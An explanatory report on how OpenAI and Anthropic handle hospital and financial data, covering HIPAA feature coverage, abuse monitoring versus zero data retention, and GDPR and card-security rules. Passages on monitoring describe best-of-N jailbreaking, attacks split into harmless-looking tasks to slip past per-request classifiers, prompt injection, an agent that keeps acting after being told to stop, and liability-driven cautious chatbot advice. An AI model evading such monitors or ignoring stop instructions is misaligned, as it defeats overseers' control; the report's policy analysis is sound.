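The agreement covers some features, so staff may use them with patients' data. Other features are available but not covered, so staff must keep patients' data out of them. An administrator often has to switch these on first. Anthropic disables some features for organisations that apply its HIPAA settings to its two desktop agents, Claude Code for programming and Cowork for office tasks.

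The table combines OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality*, updated around 10 November 2026, with Anthropic's coverage tables from early November.

| Feature | OpenAI's hospital workspace, about 10 November 2026 | Claude Code and Cowork with HIPAA settings, early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Covers "shared memory". Doesn't cover "improved memory", which draws on past chats and is off until an administrator enables it | Covers memory stored on the user's own computer |
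| Web search | Covers searches of OpenAI's own index | Covers search, which is off in Cowork until an owner enables it. Opening a given web address is unavailable |
| Connected apps | Covers the use of apps, but not necessarily the outside service | No coverage. An owner must switch on each connector |
| Agents acting on a computer | Covers control of a Windows computer. Doesn't cover browsing or network access by cloud agents, which are off by default | Control of the screen is unavailable |

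Web search is the clearest example of how the contract changes a product. According to OpenAI's March guide, a search in the ordinary enterprise version could send information, such as a query about a named patient's lithium dose, to outside search companies that were not party to the contract, so staff could not use it with patients' data. OpenAI kept search in the hospital workspace, but there it uses its own index and sends no queries to companies such as Microsoft's Bing. Doctors may miss some recent or obscure pages that the index lacks.

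OpenAI's handling of the memory feature looks more like an unfinished review. On 8 January 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT Regulated Workspace Features* (2026) included memory among the functions for hospital workspaces. The March guide put memory in the ordinary enterprise version among features that OpenAI had "not evaluated" for HIPAA compliance. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Healthcare and Regulated Workspace functionality* still listed memory as covered in hospital workspaces around 4 June, but by November OpenAI had released the newer "improved memory" without covering it. Memory does pose a data risk, because it could bring one patient's details into a chat about another. That risk doesn't explain why coverage depended on which edition of ChatGPT a hospital had bought, although the two editions may have stored memories differently.

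Third parties are also the obstacle for connected apps. If a doctor asks an assistant to search a hospital's Google Drive, the AI supplier's agreement can't bind Google, so the hospital needs its own agreement with Google. Anthropic's agreement covers neither standard connectors nor connector programs set up on staff computers, but its defaults depend partly on who controls the connection. An owner (a senior administrator of the account) must switch on each standard connector, while staff can set up a connector program without an owner's help unless the hospital has blocked it.

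OpenAI's plugin for Epic, a widely used patient records system, is set up more carefully. As OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare* described it around 20 October, an administrator must connect the hospital's Epic system, and each user then signs in with their own Epic account. The assistant can read only the charts the user is allowed to see, and can't change them.

Agents are the feature with the best-documented data risk. In January OpenAI left its browsing agent and its coding agent, Codex, out of the hospital workspace's standard functions. It warned about prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file take over the agent, and about agents leaking data to outsiders. By November it covered Codex and control of a Windows computer, but it still excluded browsing and open network access by agents in its cloud. The remaining exclusions fit the January warning fairly well,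 since an agent without internet access has fewer ways to load a malicious page or send data out.

Anthropic's position on agents is harder to explain by risk. It disables screen control in Claude Code and Cowork under the HIPAA settings but covers it for organisations that build their own software on its models, although the danger from a hidden instruction is much the same in both. A likelier reason is that screen control in Claude Code was still in beta, and Anthropic's agreement excludes beta features. An archived copy of Anthropic's *Business Associate Agreements (BAA) for Commercial Customers* from 28 April excluded Cowork itself as a beta, but by early November Anthropic covered the desktop version.

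Coverage is a poor guide to a feature's overall safety. Anthropic covers a mode in which Claude Code acts without asking the user for permission, and leaves it available unless the hospital blocks it. Anthropic explains that coverage means only that the agreement applies. Its definition of the covered product excludes Claude Code sessions that staff run inside two popular programming tools, even though those sessions run on the same computer with the same HIPAA settings. The settings are meant to protect patients' data, but they also disable a safeguard that could help protect it, Anthropic's security scanning of add-on skills and plugins. The hospital therefore has to check each add-on itself.

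Hospitals can get these agreements more easily than before. In April Anthropic offered one only after reviewing the customer's use. By early December, according to Anthropic's *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans*, eligible organisations could accept standard terms with a click, although only the account's primary owner could do so. The organisation can't negotiate the terms or reverse its acceptance from its settings.

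### One message in three accounts

Suppose Dana Whitlock is eight weeks pregnant and takes lithium for bipolar disorder, and her hands have been shaking since Tuesday. OpenAI could receive these facts in three ways. She could type them into ChatGPT herself, or her doctor could type them, with her name, into the hospital's workspace or a personal ChatGPT for Clinicians account, which OpenAI offers free to verified American clinicians.

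| | Dana's own ChatGPT, late November 2026 | Hospital workspace, October and November 2026 | Clinician's own account, early June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business associate agreement | Not offered | Available to the hospital | Optional, signed by the clinician in the settings |
| Training on the chat | Depends on her settings | No | No |
| Memory | If on, can carry facts into later chats | Improved memory off by default and closed to patients' data | Included |
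| Medical records | She can connect her own | Read-only Epic access if the hospital sets it up | No Epic plugin |
| Who chooses the settings | Dana | Administrators | The clinician |

These differences arise because HIPAA covers information about Dana's pregnancy and diagnosis when a hospital or its contractor handles it, but not when she gives it to a company herself. MedCity News (2026) points out that a business associate agreement with her would be meaningless because HIPAA doesn't regulate her.

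When a patient connects her medical records to ChatGPT Health, HIPAA doesn't protect the copy in ChatGPT, though it still covers the hospital's original. EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026) quotes Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the privacy group, who calls this loss of protection "dangerous".

The clinician's account is legally the most awkward of the three. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* tells users not to enter protected health information unless they have an agreement and the authority to sign one. A doctor in private practice can probably sign for herself, but one employed by a hospital may not have that authority. She could then be allowed to enter a patient's name in the hospital's workspace but not in her own account, even though OpenAI runs both.

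Changes during 2026 support the view that the legal position matters more than the sensitivity of the data. Around 22 May, OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?* promised consumers that health chats would stay in a separate space, that their contents would never flow into ordinary chats, and that OpenAI would not train its main models on them. By late November, OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* described a new version in which health chats could create memories for use elsewhere and the user's settings decided whether OpenAI could train on those chats. OpenAI still did not train on the connected records themselves, and it kept chats from the earlier version separate. Over the same period, it kept the hospital version's improved memory off by default and barred patients' data from it.

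Consumers have some legal protection. In Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026), Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that the United States has no general privacy law, but some states have laws on health data. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice*, updated on 19 November, lists those of Washington and Nevada. Washington's My Health My Data Act generally requires consent to collect more health data than a requested service needs. It also lets people sue through the state's consumer protection law. If Dana lived in Washington, she could therefore have a claim against a chatbot company, even though HIPAA would not give her one against a hospital.

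At the federal level, the FTC can act against a company that breaks its published privacy promises. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less.

### Reasons for cautious defaults

A supplier can't easily tell whether a hospital's staff will put patients' data into a new feature. If the supplier enables the feature before checking where the data goes, one careless prompt could cause a reportable breach for the hospital and possibly for the supplier. It is therefore reasonable for the supplier to leave the feature off until an administrator has read the warning. The supplier also loses little by doing so, because the hospital bears most of the disadvantage of a missing feature.

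Hospitals have reasons beyond penalties to restrict AI features. Rader and Brownstein, who work at Boston Children's Hospital, argue in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility* (2026) that a doctor thinks about the patient in the room, while a health system depends on public trust for decades. Their example is the data platform that Palantir, an American company, runs for England's National Health Service. NHS England credits the platform with about 110,000 extra patients treated in operating theatres. Yet around 60,000 people withdrew their records over roughly four months in mid-2026, after press coverage of Palantir's role, even though the use of the data was legally permitted.

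Some hospitals have put their own controls around AI models instead of relying only on a supplier's chat product. *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement* (2026) describes Versa, a platform at the University of California, San Francisco, that accesses AI models through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. The university controls access and logs activity, and its privacy, legal and IT staff continually review the platform. A small clinic could hardly afford this, so it depends much more on the supplier's defaults.

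### Wrong advice

An assistant might tell Dana's doctor that her tremor is harmless when it may mean that the lithium in her blood has reached a toxic level. The privacy terms don't cover this error because no data has leaked. OpenAI's agreement assigns the risk of bad advice to the hospital, which must test the model's accuracy for its own uses and let only qualified people use the output in care. OpenAI disclaims responsibility for any diagnosis or treatment.

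Outside hospitals, there may be no qualified person involved. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) describes a 60-year-old man who reportedly replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after asking ChatGPT how to cut down on chloride. Bromide builds up in the body and can cause psychosis. Turning off memory or web search for privacy reasons would not have helped him.

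Liability for medical advice, which is separate from privacy liability, may already affect what chatbots tell patients. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long randomised experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. Some patients were offered a chatbot before seeing the doctor, and 17% of them used it. The chatbot attached cautions to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time.

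Among patients offered the chatbot, the share who received any prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share who had a test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. Total spending did not change, and Chen and colleagues found no sign of worse health in the short term. They can't tell whether patients were better off, because some of the prescriptions they didn't get may have been useful and some of the extra tests may have been unnecessary.

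Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers' fear of lawsuits. A developer risks a claim if a drug its model recommended does harm, whereas patients and the health system pay for needless tests. They add that OpenAI's published rules for its models at the time included protecting the company from legal harm. This explanation is plausible, but a cautious doctor who didn't fear being sued would also warn people about taking antibiotics without medical advice. The experiment provides much better evidence about the effect of the models' advice than about the reasons for it.

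### Staff who use unapproved tools

If a hospital disables too many AI features, staff may take their questions to a consumer chatbot, and the hospital will have no agreement with the provider and no logs of the use. Surveys show that many clinicians use tools their hospital has not approved, but the surveys are much weaker evidence that restrictions cause this.

The largest American survey here is an online survey of 518 health workers, half of them administrators, which Wolters Kluwer (2026) commissioned in December 2025. The company sells clinical software, so it benefits if hospitals worry about unapproved alternatives. Seventeen per cent of respondents had used an unauthorised AI tool. The 40% often cited in news reports is the share who had come across such a tool but not used it, as BenefitsPRO's *Unsanctioned AI tool usage surges in health care amid staff burnout* (2026) makes clear.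 Wolters Kluwer reports that, of those who had used one, 45% mainly wanted to work faster and 24% mainly wanted better functionality.

Other surveys give higher figures. *Shadow AI goes 'mainstream' in healthcare*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes a Black Book survey published the same month. In that survey, 58% of 136 front-line staff had used a general AI tool such as ChatGPT or Copilot for work in the past month, though some of them may have had permission.

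Pungitore and Mosier (2026) found in *Assessment of Non-Institutional AI Tool Usage Among Clinicians* that 43 of 44 clinicians in Tucson, Arizona, had used AI tools their institution did not provide. But they had invited about 2,000 people, and those who like AI were probably the most likely to answer. If none of the people who didn't answer had used such tools, the share would be about 2%.

*Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reliable survey, from a hospital in Atlanta. Of the 70 clinicians asked in August and September 2025, 54 replied, and 36 of them used AI that the hospital had not endorsed. Even if none of the 16 who did not reply used AI, that is just over half of those asked. Most users chose OpenEvidence, a search tool for medical professionals, and only four chose ChatGPT. Clinicians can ask about a rare side effect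 without naming a patient, so these figures don't show how often protected information left the hospital.

The survey can't show that restrictions drive staff to other tools, because the Atlanta hospital had not offered a restricted tool that they could reject. But seven of the 18 clinicians who did not use AI gave the lack of hospital approval or access as a reason, a small sign that official caution stops some clinicians from using AI.

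Doctors' explanations give the idea more support. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) analysed what 357 physicians wrote about using unauthorised tools. According to Rader and Brownstein's summary, the tools filled gaps in hospital systems, reduced mental workload and gave access to knowledge that was hard to reach through official channels. However, the tools were unauthorised because they lacked approval under European medical device law, so privacy rules were not the only barrier.

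A hospital could test the effect of restrictions by introducing an assistant in stages and counting visits to outside chatbots from its network before and after each stage. Duke University's health system has used a rollout that would suit this kind of test. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, an AI tool that searches and summarises patients' records, which clinicians could use only after completing training. Registered nurses could not get the system-wide version, although those from earlier trials kept their access. If nurses without Scout turned to outside chatbots more than similar nurses who had it, that would be better evidence of the effect of restrictions than any of these surveys.

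## Deleting prompts or keeping them to detect misuse

After an AI model answers a hospital's question about a patient, its supplier can delete the text or keep a copy. Privacy law gives the hospital reasons to want it deleted, but stored text helps the supplier notice people who use its models for fraud or to break into computers. In 2026 this conflict became an open dispute between Anthropic and some of its largest customers.

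### How abuse monitoring works

An automated classifier, usually a smaller model trained to recognise harmful requests, scores each prompt and answer and can block a request immediately. The supplier also logs the text so that other software, and sometimes an employee, can check it later. OpenAI keeps logs from its API, which lets other companies' software use its models, for up to 30 days by default. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or to protect its services or other people from harm.

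Blocking works poorly when each request looks harmless. In a hypothetical example, a classifier flags 1% of requests from honest accounts and 5% of requests from attackers' accounts. One account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and every account sends 1,000 requests a month. The chance that any single flag came from an attacker is about 1 in 2,000. But over a month, an honest account collects about 10 flags and an attacker's about 50. If a supplier investigated every account with at least 30 flags, it would find more than 99% of the attackers and investigate fewer than one in a million honest accounts.

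A firm that tests its clients' computer security will trigger many flags for legitimate reasons, and the supplier may have to read its prompts to tell it from an attacker. But suppliers can count flags without storing prompts, and they already do so for customers whose text they delete. Under its March HIPAA guide, OpenAI may keep the types, dates, counts and confidence scores of flags indefinitely, provided they include none of the customer's text. Anthropic also keeps classifier results under its zero-retention agreements.

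The case for keeping the text therefore depends on misuse that flag counts would miss. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives two kinds of example. The first is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps making small changes to a refused prompt, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model answers. Flag counts would probably reveal this, since the classifier should catch many of the failed attempts. The second, espionage and extortion campaigns, supports the case better. An attacker who divides the work into ordinary-looking tasks may raise no flags, and the plan becomes visible only when somebody compares the tasks.

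A supplier can also search the past month's stored text for a newly discovered method of attack, or use it to check whether earlier flags were mistakes. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds the case of an AI agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop, which may not be apparent from any single request.

### Why customers want prompts deleted

Under zero data retention, the supplier doesn't store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering. But OpenAI still keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and features such as file storage can't work without keeping data.

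Suppose a hospital sends 2,000 patients' notes a day to an AI supplier that keeps them for 30 days. The supplier would hold 60,000 notes at any time, and a thief who got in once could take them all. With zero retention, the thief would get only the notes the supplier processed during the break-in. The size of the breach matters legally because HIPAA requires a hospital to notify the Department of Health and Human Services within 60 days of discovering a breach that affects 500 or more people, and usually to tell the local press as well.

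Patients also benefit from deletion, though perhaps less than the hospital does. The hospital keeps the same notes in its own records for years, so deleting the supplier's copy protects patients only against exposure at the supplier. The hospital loses little by refusing to let the supplier keep the text, because if an attacker uses the model against another organisation, the victims usually have no connection to the hospital, and HIPAA gives them no claim against the hospital.

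Some of the pressure to delete prompts comes from the paperwork involved in storing them. Anthropic explains in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (1 September 2026) that when a business adds another supplier that stores its data, it must notify all its customers and update contracts. Many businesses must also follow rules about who may see legally privileged documents, non-public information or drug safety reports. Under such rules, an Anthropic employee might not be allowed to read a flagged prompt, even if nothing leaked.

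Other customers want deletion for reasons unrelated to privacy law. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests of one Anthropic model because that would have exposed its private test questions. So a demand for zero retention is, on its own, weak evidence that a customer fears privacy penalties.

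### The court order of 2025

A supplier's promise to delete text after 30 days also depends on the courts. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including chats that users had erased themselves. The order came in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, who wanted the logs as possible evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles, not to detect misuse.

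OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and lost. The two sides later agreed to lift the general duty to preserve new chats, which ended on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue saving those of certain accounts the publishers had identified. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026. Some people can still be identified after their names are removed from chats, for the same reasons as with hospital notes.

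OpenAI said that the preservation order did not affect customers with zero retention because it had never stored their data. The strongest practical argument for zero retention over a short retention period is that it leaves no text for a company to preserve if a court suspends its deletion schedule.

### Whether HIPAA required deletion

HIPAA sets no fixed period after which an AI supplier must delete patients' data, but the supplier's contract with the hospital must require the supplier to return or destroy the data when the contract ends, if feasible. The contract may also let the supplier use the data for its own "proper management and administration", which arguably includes detecting misuse of its service. HIPAA's security rule requires hospitals and their contractors to record and examine activity in systems that hold patients' data, though these records can show who opened a note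 without including its text.

The suppliers' contracts have often been stricter. OpenAI (2026) stated in January that a hospital could use its API for patients' data only with zero retention or "modified abuse monitoring". Under modified monitoring, OpenAI didn't log the customer's text for abuse monitoring or human review, but the customer could still use features that stored it. Under either arrangement, the hospital could send patients' data through the parts of the API that OpenAI listed, "even if data is retained". OpenAI was therefore willing to store patients' data, but not in logs its reviewers might read.

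OpenAI's March guide repeats the condition for the API, but under the same agreement OpenAI keeps ChatGPT Enterprise chats for the length of the contract unless the customer deletes them or chooses a shorter period. HIPAA can't explain why, under a three-year contract, OpenAI could keep a patient's details for three years in one product but refuse to log them for 30 days in another. The guide also restricts the exemption from logging to health data unless the customer signs separate terms, so OpenAI seems to have regarded the exemption as a concession worth limiting.

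By late November, OpenAI had gone further, reserving the right to withdraw zero retention or modified monitoring for particular models and customers after written notice. It could then move those customers to one of two other arrangements. Under the first, OpenAI keeps their text in encrypted logs and lets no person read it unless the law requires that. It can impose the second if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, and may then keep text that its classifiers flag and let staff read it. Hospitals with a business associate agreement may send patients' data under either arrangement.

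Anthropic changed its position more openly. In 2024 it offered its HIPAA agreement only for its API, and only to customers who qualified for zero retention. In 2026, as Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* shows, it offered a "HIPAA-ready" API that keeps text for the standard period. A hospital cannot combine this API with zero retention in the same account. Zero retention is still a condition of coverage in one case, when a customer uses Claude Code, the programming agent, through an ordinary API account.

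HIPAA never required zero retention. The early contracts most likely required it because deletion was the cheapest way to comply. A company that keeps patients' data in its abuse logs needs access controls, trained reviewers and a way to report breaches to hospitals. In 2024 Anthropic could avoid much of that work by refusing to keep the data. Patients benefited because fewer people could read their notes, but the zero-retention condition limited Anthropic's own exposure at least as directly. When its best models later came with a retention requirement, the HIPAA-ready API also let Anthropic sell them to hospitals, which the 2024 condition would have prevented.

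### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model, and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions for approved partners. It required customers using either model to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. Most customers noticed no change, because Anthropic already kept their text. The rule affected organisations with zero-retention agreements, which could continue using older models on the old terms. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), by the research firm Forrester, states that the requirement overrode these agreements for any traffic sent to the new models, with no opt-out.

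By default, Anthropic's staff could not read the stored text, but a small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation in certain circumstances, such as after an automated flag. A tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. Anthropic deleted the text after 30 days unless it had flagged the text or was legally required to keep it. The DeepLearning.AI article reports that Anthropic could keep flagged text for up to two years.

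Cloud companies that resell Anthropic's models also had to apply the rule. AWS's *Data retention* describes how Amazon did so on Bedrock, its service for using other companies' models. Customers could choose to have nothing stored, to let Amazon store the text, or to let Amazon share it with the model's maker. Fable 5 worked only with the last setting, and Amazon blocked requests from accounts with any other setting. Forrester's "no opt-out" was not quite right, though, because Amazon invited customers who needed zero retention to ask whether they were eligible for an exception.

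Under Amazon's terms at launch, Anthropic received the text. Under a later version of Anthropic's own rules, text retained through Amazon's Bedrock or Google's service stays in that company's cloud. Microsoft customers with zero retention had to set up a separate subscription to use the models.

Many businesses avoided the models because of the data retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them. Anthropic had predicted in an August risk report, which the DeepLearning.AI article quotes, that the requirement would be unpopular and could hurt its business if competitors did not impose the same rule.

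OpenAI, by contrast, promised on 19 August to continue offering zero retention for its most capable models, and previewed a monitoring system called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented the two companies' policies as opposites. A day after OpenAI's announcement, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule.

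Anthropic announced the details of the system, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. It said it had designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Anthropic could hardly have begun consulting that many customers after OpenAI's post, so customers' objections probably led to the design, though competition may have affected the timing. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero retention.

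### Storing the logs with the customer

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a bank can keep its prompts and outputs in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Software scans a rolling window of this text for patterns that suggest problems such as stolen login details. If it finds one, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or outputs. The bank's security staff collect the report and investigate using their own logs. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, adds that Amazon and Google run the monitoring themselves for customers who use Anthropic's models through their services.

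OpenAI's system is similar but stores less. According to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's account of OpenAI's technical guide, the system saves only the exchanges that a classifier flags or a sampling rule selects. It encrypts them and saves them to the customer's storage, where the customer must keep them for 30 days. OpenAI sees the category and severity of an alert but not the text of the exchange, and can use these to decide whether to act against the account.

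These designs protect the text from the supplier's employees, but the supplier's software still has to decrypt and read it. The DeepLearning.AI article, written before OpenAI's system became available, criticised both companies for not explaining how this would work or publishing an independent audit. OpenAI has since published a technical paper.

Customers also take on work and risk that the supplier used to bear. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm must now staff the queue of alerts. The firm also stores up to 30 days of its employees' prompts, which a thief could steal or an opponent in a lawsuit could demand. If those prompts contain a patient's details, there is one more copy of them than under plain zero retention.

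A warning sent to the customer is useful if an outsider has stolen an employee's login, but much less so if the customer's own managers are responsible for the misuse or nobody reads the alerts. Separate storage may also make it harder to detect attacks spread over several organisations. Anthropic had justified retention partly by the need to compare activity across accounts, but it did not explain in its announcement whether the software can compare text held by different customers.

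The new system reached public beta in late November, when *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The 30-day rule remained. In early December, requests to these models still failed if retention was off, unless Anthropic had expressly authorised zero retention for the organisation, according to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*. By then, Anthropic's list of models under the rule, *Covered Models*, included Fable 5.2.

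| | Anthropic's most capable models, early December 2026 | OpenAI's API, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Keeps text for at least 30 days | Keeps text for up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Zero retention | For organisations that Anthropic authorises | For customers that OpenAI approves; it can exclude particular models after written notice |
| Monitoring with storage under the customer's control | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in public beta | Private Safety Processing |
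| Patients' data | Allowed with 30-day retention in HIPAA-ready services | Allowed without content logging, and under two arrangements in which OpenAI keeps text |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions are closer than the publicity in August suggested. Anthropic generally keeps text but makes exceptions, and OpenAI promises not to keep it but reserves the right to do so in some cases. Neither company offers zero retention to someone who types the same medical facts into a personal account.

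### Storage and security under the GDPR

The GDPR's storage limitation principle lets an organisation keep personal data in identifiable form for no longer than its purpose requires. It sets no maximum number of days, but a supplier that keeps prompts for 30 days must be able to explain why a week would not be enough. Willing's claim that storing proprietary data for the 30-day rule violates GDPR requirements is too strong, both because there is no fixed limit and because the GDPR covers only personal data, which proprietary data may or may not include.

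The duty to keep personal data secure is a reason both to keep prompts and to delete them. Suppose a thief steals an employee's login and uses the company's AI agent to search its customer files. A month of logs would help the company discover the theft and work out whose data the thief saw. The company would need that information for the breach notice it may have to send its regulator within 72 hours. But the logs are also another collection of personal data that the company has to protect.

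Whether a company can justify keeping prompt logs depends largely on whose purpose they serve. A bank can fairly easily justify keeping them to protect its own systems. A supplier that keeps them to protect third parties from misuse is pursuing its own purpose, so it may become a controller for that processing and need its own legal basis. The GDPR's preamble recognises network security as a legitimate interest if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. Keeping health data is harder to justify, because legitimate interest is not among the conditions that permit its use. Storing the logs under the customer's control avoids some of this difficulty, because the customer can keep them for its own security.

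The GDPR's maximum fines slightly favour deletion. Keeping data too long falls under the 4% maximum, while breaching the specific article on security falls under the 2% maximum. The gap is smaller in practice, because a regulator can also treat poor security as a breach of the GDPR's basic principles, which falls under the 4% maximum. The GDPR doesn't penalise a company merely because its AI supplier deleted text that would have revealed an attack on somebody else.

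OpenAI stores API customers' data in Europe only if they have zero retention, modified monitoring or one of the two newer arrangements, which rules out ordinary abuse logging. It sets no such condition for storage in the United States, but it applies similar ones in Australia, Canada, Japan and several other countries outside the EU. The cause may be where OpenAI runs its abuse monitoring rather than European law, so the condition is poor evidence that GDPR fines changed anything.

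### Evidence for retention and deletion

There is reasonable evidence that some misuse extends over many sessions. Pogorelec cites a September threat report from Anthropic that described an operation against roughly 50 organisations. In that operation, an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen login details from one session to the next. A classifier that looked at each request separately could easily have missed the connection between them.

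This doesn't show that the 30-day rule was needed. Anthropic already stored most customers' text, so the rule added only the traffic of organisations with zero retention. Whether it was needed depends on how many attacks in those organisations' accounts Anthropic caught only because it had stored the text. Its September announcement refers to "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse, some involving stolen business logins, but doesn't give that number.

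Anthropic's exceptions suggest that keeping prompts adds only a modest benefit for some customers. The company let eligible organisations use Fable models with zero retention for months while it built the new system. It presumably chose customers it trusted, it limited them mainly to internal business uses, and its classifiers still checked each request. Even so, Anthropic probably would not have made the offer if it considered stored prompts indispensable for these customers.

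Anthropic could measure the benefit of keeping prompts using text it has already stored. It could run its detectors on flag counts alone, then on one day, seven days and 30 days of text, and publish how many confirmed attacks each version found. If seven days of text were enough to find nearly all of them, the 30-day period would be hard to defend under the GDPR. If flag counts worked nearly as well as text, the retention rule would also be hard to defend.

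But stored prompts can leak. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text. Zero retention would have prevented the chats from being exposed, but so would requiring a password. Because the mistake was so elementary, the incident doesn't show how often an encrypted log with restricted access would leak.

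## Bank assistants, card numbers and record-keeping

Privacy and card-security rules give financial firms reasons to store less data, while record-keeping rules make brokers store more. A US brokerage may still have to keep its own copies of AI conversations for three years, even if it has its AI supplier delete every prompt immediately. Several of these rules make exceptions for what other laws require, so they conflict less often than this example suggests.

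### Which rules apply to which firm

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act requires financial firms to protect customers' data, but the detailed rules differ across the industry. The FTC's Safeguards Rule covers firms such as mortgage brokers, payday lenders and tax preparers. eCFR's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information*, as of August 2026, requires these firms to encrypt customer information when storing it or sending it over outside networks, unless this is infeasible and their security head approves an alternative. They must also log what staff do with the information and require suppliers by contract to meet similar standards. They must dispose of the information within two years of last using it to serve a customer, unless they have a legitimate business need for it or the law requires them to keep it.

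Banks have more discretion. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidelines Establishing Information Security Standards* tell a bank to consider encryption, monitoring and similar measures and adopt those it concludes are appropriate.

Brokers, registered investment advisers and funds follow the SEC's Regulation S-P. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Reminder* (2026), the 2024 amendments applied to larger firms from 3 December 2025 and to smaller ones from 3 June 2026. A firm must tell customers about a breach within 30 days, unless it investigates and finds that the data is unlikely to be used in a way that causes them substantial harm or inconvenience. The FTC's rule requires a firm to notify the agency if someone obtains unencrypted information about at least 500 consumers, even if the information is harmless.

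Under the FTC's rule, the fact that someone is a customer can itself be protected information, so almost any customer's name in a lender's chat is covered. These rules require the firm to secure the data and supervise the supplier, but none requires it to mask the name before an AI model reads it.

Card-security and brokerage rules also matter for assistants. PCI DSS, the card industry's contractual standard, binds any firm that stores, processes or transmits card data. SEC Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep communications relating to their "business as such", including internal ones. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, also requires them to supervise staff and review what staff send to customers. The SEC's rule covers a banking group's brokerage arm but not its bank's chatbot for ordinary current accounts.

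| Rules | Who must follow them | Main effect on an assistant | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Safeguards Rule | Many non-bank financial firms | Encrypt data, log access, delete within two years of last use, with exceptions | In force |
| Bank security guidelines | Banks | Choose suitable security measures and supervise suppliers | In force since 2001 |
| Regulation S-P | Brokers, registered advisers, funds | Protect data and tell customers about harmful breaches | Amended version applies to all firms |
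| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Firms that handle card data | Hide card numbers and don't store security codes | Last new requirements took effect on 31 March 2025 |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Brokers | Keep business communications for at least three years, the first two within easy reach | In force, with changes on the SEC's agenda |
| FINRA Rules 2210 and 3110 | Brokers | Supervise the assistant and review its messages to customers | In force, with changes to Rule 2210 proposed in July |

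### One message to a broker's assistant

Suppose a customer sends this to a broker's assistant, quoting a debit card from another bank:

> This is Grant Mercer. Someone stole my debit card, 4111 1111 1111 1111, code 737. Sell 40 shares of Ford so I can cover the rent.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) lets the broker store the card number, even in a log, if the number is made unreadable. The broker can encrypt the number, replace it with a token or permanently remove some of the digits. On screen, staff without a business need for more may see only the opening digits that identify the bank and the last four.

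The standard is stricter about the security code. After a payment is authorised, only card issuers and companies that support them may store the code, and only if issuing cards requires it. Everyone else must destroy it, even if it is encrypted. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Frequently Asked Question* on the subject explains that the ban applies even to a firm that holds no card numbers, because a thief could use a customer's email address to match a security code stolen from that firm with a card number stolen from another.

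The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* extend this approach to AI systems. They advise firms to keep unprotected card data away from the model and to use a token or shortened number instead if that is enough for the task. They also recommend logging prompts and the model's reasoning where possible. A firm can do both only if it masks the card data before writing the log.

| Part of the message | What the model receives | What the broker's archive keeps |
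|---|---|---|
| Card number | A token or the last four digits | The number in encrypted or shortened form |
| Security code | Nothing | Nothing, unless a law requires it |
| Customer's name | The name, if the supplier is under contract to protect it | The name |
| Order to sell Ford shares | The full order | The full order |

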